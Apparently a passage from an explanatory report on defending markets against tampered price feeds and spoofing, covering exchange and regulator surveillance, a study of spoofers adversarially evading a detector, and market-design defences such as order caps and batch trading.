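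A broker's price feed creates the same shared risk if it sends one false price to all customers. Nehemya and colleagues warn that orders from the fooled programs would then misrepresent supply and demand, which could mislead systems that the original attack could not.

A trader who decides alone has no reason to count these losses. Suppose 100 customers of one broker each face a 10% chance a year of losing $20,000 to a tampered feed. Each expects to lose $2,000 a year, so none would pay $12,000 for a second feed. Together they expect to lose $200,000, so a single $12,000 comparison for all of them would be worth nearly 17 times its cost.

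The broker is the obvious party to make that comparison, unless the broker is the attacker. Filters for misleading orders have a similar problem. In the simulated market, no trader gained by being the only one to use them.

### What exchanges and regulators can see

A regulator doesn't have to decide within milliseconds. Nehemya and colleagues suggest that regulators compare data from many brokers and run complex detectors, even if only after a market has behaved strangely. A regulator could subscribe to each broker's feed as an ordinary customer and check it against the exchange's records. This would expose a broker that sent false prices to everyone, but not an intruder who altered the data on one customer's connection. The exchange would miss both, because the change happens after the data leave its systems.

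Exchanges have a much greater advantage against misleading orders because they can link orders to the accounts that sent them. *Learning Not to Spoof* describes a study of private data from a Brazilian broker, in which every trader had a consistent, anonymous identifier. With these identifiers, simple rules designed by experts could pick out likely spoofing. Combining orders from several accounts could reveal more. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) proposes that firms pool the orders of all their AI agents, since agents that spoof together may each look innocent alone.

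The exchange's surveillance worked in the Timber Hill case, although the prosecution failed. Its system raised automatic alarms several times between December 2007 and March 2008, according to the judgment published by the Courts of Norway. The exchange investigated, and its report to the financial regulator led to the criminal case.

The CFTC was slower to modernise. Markets Media's *CFTC Enhances Surveillance with Nasdaq Technology* (2025) reports that the agency relied on a system from the 1990s until 2025, when it began replacing it with surveillance software from Nasdaq. Finadium's *CFTC boosts market surveillance with Nasdaq tech* reports that the new system gives the agency automated alerts and cross-market analysis for the first time. Cross-market analysis should help with cases like the 2026 settlement, in which the trader allegedly spoofed in one contract to trade in others.

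A-Team Insight's *CFTC Deploys Nasdaq Market Surveillance Technology to Strengthen Market Integrity* reports that more than 50 exchanges and 20 regulators already used Nasdaq's market surveillance software. *An Explainable Market Integrity Monitoring System with Multi-Source Attention Signals* (2026) says that only the largest trading firms can afford comprehensive surveillance.

*Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that regulators now also use AI to monitor exposures and communications. Britain's FCA is considering AI agents that would help staff review cases but leave the difficult judgements to people, according to *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (EconoTimes, 2026).

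Confirmed cases of manipulation are so rare that it is hard to tell how much these systems miss. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) therefore treats days without a documented case as unverified rather than clean. Enforcement is also slow. The New York trader settled more than six years after the last alleged spoof, so the penalty may deter others but came too late to protect the traders on the other side.

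### Spoofers that learn to avoid detection

A spoofer who knows an exchange is watching can disguise their orders. In *Market Manipulation* (2020), Wang and Wellman used machine learning to measure how much this disguise costs the spoofer.

The researchers simulated 30,000 trading sessions and kept the nearly 11,000 in which the spoofer traded at the start and then moved the price at least ten price steps in the direction it wanted. For each of these, they recorded the spoofer's orders and the orders that an honest market maker would have placed in the same conditions. They trained a detector to tell the two apart. A second network, the generator, then rewrote the spoofer's orders to look like the market maker's while changing them as little as possible. The researchers retrained the detector on the disguised orders, trained a new generator against it, and repeated the process. They also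 ran each set of disguised orders through the simulated market to measure how far it still moved the price.

| Strategy | Price distortion, compared with the original | Caught by the existing detector | Caught after retraining | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofer | 100% | 100% | – | 411 |
| First disguise | 50% | 0.6% | 100% | 362 |
| Second disguise | 30% | 0% | 100% | 310 |
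| Third disguise | 22% | 0% | 100% | 303 |
| Same trades without spoofing | 0% | – | – | 324 |

Each new disguise fooled the existing detector almost completely until the detector was retrained to catch it. But the disguises became less useful to the spoofer. The first kept about 44% of the extra profit from spoofing, while the second and third earned no more than honest trading. The 22% distortion in the third round overstates the remaining effect, because the measure can't fall below zero and so includes some random price changes as manipulation, which is why even the honest market maker's orders scored 15%.

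A detector can therefore be useful even when attackers evade it, because evasion may force them to give up most of what made the attack profitable. But the result may overstate the detector's value. The generator was trained to resemble the original spoofer, not to move the price or make money, so a spoofer who aimed directly at profit might keep more of it. Wang and Wellman also leave open whether a better disguise would be more successful. The detector also only had to distinguish spoofing from the trading of one type of market maker.

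Some commercial AI models may refuse to help disguise an attack. When Nandi and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to find spoofing strategies that would evade their rules, it declined in all 240 rounds. They tried only one prompt, and they noted that a refusal doesn't limit what a person or a search algorithm can find.

### Changing how the market works

An exchange can also make misleading orders less effective without identifying them, for example by hiding the best few price levels. In the simulation described earlier, this helped in calm markets and did harm in markets with large shocks. The 2018 study by Wang and colleagues tested whether a spoofer could get around the defence by placing small orders to discover the hidden prices. This could raise the spoofer's profit, but with the smallest price steps it took between 5 and 19 attempts each time. Larger steps needed fewer attempts but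 caused more unwanted trades. The repeated orders and cancellations would also make the spoofer easier to identify.

Another option is to cap the total size of unfilled orders that one account may show on each side of the book. Nandi and colleagues tested this cap together with several other order checks. It reduced spoofing strategies' gains from moving the price, but the reduction was smaller when only orders near the best price affected the market.

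To measure the cost to an honest trader, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 an ordinary market-making task. The checks reduced its two-sided trading, the amount it both bought and sold, by about 15%. Most of this reduction probably came from checks other than the cap on total size, since only 9 of the 89 rejected orders broke that cap, while 63 broke a limit on the number of price levels. An exchange might therefore get much of the benefit at a lower cost by using the cap alone.

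Some economists have proposed charging a fee for each cancelled order. This would make spoofing more expensive, but critics cited by Wang and colleagues argue that it would also discourage honest market makers, who have to cancel orders whenever prices change. The fee could also slow a market's recovery from a crash.

A more radical change is to trade in frequent batches. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them at a single price. *Towards Manipulation-Resistant Markets*, a set of slides from a research talk, lists less frequent and less effective manipulation as benefits, but gives no figures.

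The direct cost of waiting would be small for most traders. With batches every tenth of a second, an order would wait 50 milliseconds on average, during which the $141 share from the earlier examples typically moves by about a third of a cent. Arriving a few microseconds before a rival would rarely matter, so even the fastest firms would have time to run a detector or compare two nearby feeds. They would still compete to use the latest information just before each batch closed, but a one-millisecond check would take only a hundredth of the interval.
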